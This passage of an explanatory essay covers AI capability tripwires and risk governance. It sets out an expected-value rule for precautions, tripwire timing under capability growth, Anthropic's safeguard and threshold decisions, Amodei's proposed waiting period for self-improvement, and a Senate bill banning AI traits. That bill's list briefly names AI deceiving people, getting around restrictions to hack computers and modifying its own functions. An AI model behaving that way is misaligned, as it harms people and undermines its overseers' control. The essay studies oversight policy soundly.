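### The hardest practical test

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. As a precedent for tests of more advanced weapons work, he cites an experiment in which Livermore asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

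Limit evals are too expensive to run on every model, but testers can use them to design cheaper tests of the abilities a model would need to pass a limit eval.

A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless, because conditions outside a test are messier. But nobody would have a practical way to find out except to wait and see whether it caused harm. Karnofsky therefore argues that developers should assume "a strong possibility" that the model has the ability and act accordingly, though he does not say that it probably has it. As the next calculation shows, a possibility well below 50 percent can be enough to justify acting.

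The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners was close to being a limit eval for biology, but developers had released better models by the time its results appeared. A company that relied only on such trials would always be evaluating its previous model.

### When precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the model is dangerous, averts a loss of L. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the precaution saves p × L on average. It is worth its cost when

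p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a delay costs $200 million and would avert a $10 billion loss, the ratio of cost to loss is 1 to 50, and the company should delay when the probability of danger exceeds 2 percent. At 1 percent, the delay saves $100 million on average, half of what it costs. At 5 percent, it saves $500 million. Karnofsky describes the same test in words, and he includes in the cost the benefits people lose while a model is delayed or restricted.

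When the probability is just above 2 percent, about 49 of every 50 precautions turn out to be unnecessary, so a company that follows the rule perfectly will look overcautious nearly every time.

The rule also shows when a test is worth running. In the earlier example, 5 percent of models were dangerous. If the test that detected 80 percent of them gave no alarm, the remaining risk was 1.2 percent, so the company could skip the delay. If the test that detected only 40 percent gave no alarm, the risk was still 3.4 percent. The weaker test therefore can't change the decision, because the company should delay the model whether or not the alarm sounds. If 30 percent of models were dangerous, neither test could change it.

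Different precautions have different ratios, so a company may need several tripwires for one ability. A filter on dangerous questions might be worthwhile when the probability of danger is 0.1 percent, and a long delay only when it is 10 percent. A company can also make a precaution less disruptive by aiming it better. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the remaining blocks stop nearly as much harm as before, the filter is worth having at a much lower probability of danger.

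Agreeing on the numbers is harder than agreeing on the rule. Two experts who put the danger at 1 percent and 5 percent would make opposite decisions using the same formula. Nobody has statistics on past AI catastrophes, so Karnofsky suggests expert forecasts, historical comparisons and trials in which a human expert stands in for a future AI. He still expects judgement to play a large role.

The formula also leaves out who bears the losses. A company bears much of the cost of delaying its model, but a pandemic or a large cyberattack would mostly harm other people. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of the loss from such a disaster, its break-even point would be 20 percent instead of 2. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to companies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, makes a similar argument in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*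 (2026), objecting that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Delays can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a drug, and a company may undercount that harm too.

Competition can make a precaution less effective. If rivals would release similar models and cause half the harm anyway, one company's delay averts only half the loss, and the break-even probability rises to 4 percent. A rule binding every company would avert more of the loss, so each would have reason to delay at a lower probability.

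### How far below the danger

A company also needs time to prepare. Suppose that capability doubles every four months, the company tests its models every three months, and new safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the tripwire just after a test. The company notices three months later and needs another six months, so the tripwire has to give nine months' warning. In that time capability doubles two and a quarter times:

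tripwire / dangerous level = 1 / 2^(9/4) ≈ 0.21

The tripwire therefore has to sit at about a fifth of the dangerous level. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Warning needed | Tripwire as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 21% |
| Tests every month | 7 months | 30% |
| Safeguards take two months | 5 months | 42% |
| Capability doubles every two months | 9 months | 4% |

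In this example, preparing faster helps more than testing more often, because preparation takes up most of the nine months. A company that built its safeguards in advance could set the tripwire at about 59 percent of the dangerous level and still test only every three months.

The calculation assumes steady growth, but Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking was about seven months ahead of the trend. To allow for another jump of that size, the tripwire would have to give 16 months' warning. That is four doublings, so the tripwire would have to sit at a sixteenth of the dangerous level.

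"A fifth of the dangerous level" also means nothing without a scale. Suppose a chess program became dangerous at an Elo rating of 2,800. A program with about a fifth of its playing strength would be rated about 2,530, while a fifth of the rating itself would be 560, the level of a weak beginner. The calculation works only on a scale where capability doubles at regular intervals, and nobody has such a scale for most dangerous abilities.

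METR's time horizon is the nearest substitute. If the dangerous level were 40 hours, as in the earlier example of breaking into a company network, the tripwire would be at about 8.4 hours. Models crossed that level between Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 12 hours. At four months per doubling, they would have reached 40 hours about seven months after Opus 4.6, which was barely enough time to build the safeguards. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also so uncertain that the model might have been below the tripwire or already past the dangerous level.

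Without a scale, a company can still leave what the Carnegie primer calls a "buffer" by acting when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire, before the ability is clearly present. Someone still has to judge what counts as close. A mistake does less harm if an early warning only obliges the company to start building safeguards, and the company restricts the model later, when the danger is nearer.

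### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model with its third level of safeguards. This fits the decision rule because the company acted without waiting for proof.

The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 is less explicit. Anthropic says it is treating the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For hacking, it temporarily used a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false positives. Anthropic used a similar margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

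Anthropic decided differently on CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. It judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But the company had held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which could easily mean a more than 2 percent chance of being wrong. If the loss from taking the precaution were a fiftieth of the loss it would avert, a chance above 2 percent would be enough to justify taking it.

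Safeguards for CB-2 would probably cost more, which might justify waiting for stronger evidence. Karnofsky expects that protection against state weapons programmes would have to withstand concerted attempts to steal a model or get around its restrictions. But outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing roughly what probability of danger Anthropic would accept.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and found that the case rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Such exercises resemble the real danger more closely than written questions do, but a poor result may only mean that the participants used the model badly.

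### Who decides that a model has crossed

Companies have also changed their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy, which puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests on Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single threshold misses, but it doesn't work as a tripwire because it doesn't require anyone to act at a particular point.

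Version 3.3 reworded CB-2, which previously described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but it also looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research.

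Karnofsky expected companies to start with educated guesses and refine them, so a revision isn't a sign of bad faith. But the company that revises a threshold would also face the consequences of crossing it. It could reassure outsiders by reporting, for a while, whether its models cross the old threshold and whether they cross the new one.

Outside testers provide some check. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. They could give Anthropic evidence, but the company made the release decision. When METR later concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for AI research, that finding did not by itself oblige the company to act.

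### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. It would also let the government block releases and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which he sees as a wide range of activities with no obvious dividing line. Companies have used AI for years to write routine research code. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

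The proposal would put a minimum on the time per cycle, which Ord identified as crucial to whether growth can run away. It also doesn't require anyone to know where the dangerous level is. Regulators would only have to judge whether a new model was significantly better than existing ones, and a false alarm would delay the model's use in research by a few months. But a company might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, and its staff could continue their research with older models during it.

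Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project likes the idea but thinks the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the project's estimates of how much time different measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
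| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Even so, two extra months would be only a third of the time a company in the earlier example needed to build its safeguards. By comparison, the project estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

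Lifland would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and to pause that research while the United States seeks an agreement with China. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

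Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are meant to control, for instance by imposing costs that small competitors can't afford. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to this accusation. People who design thresholds can have ties to the industry too. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

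The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. The waiting period would mostly restrict companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Applying the rules only to the largest developers would answer part of the objection, but not the worry that those developers would write the rules.

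### A ban on "precursor" traits

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would write safety rules, and companies would have to pause advanced development until those rules were ready. They would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

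The bill also bans any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing models. The ban's sponsors said that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The article also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

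The traits have a serious flaw as tripwires because most have no stated level. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, and a model that fixes a minor bug in training software has automated a small part of AI research. A trait that current systems already show can't serve as a warning that something more dangerous is coming. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

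For people who think the danger is already high, the lack of warning may not matter. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. At a probability above 50 percent, the decision rule favours even a precaution that costs half as much as the loss it would avert. The bill then makes sense as an immediate halt, and the disagreement is over the probability and whether a halt in one country would work. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but it wouldn't delay the American pause until they were reached.

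The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the original bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower law would still have to set a limit on how much AI can help with AI research.
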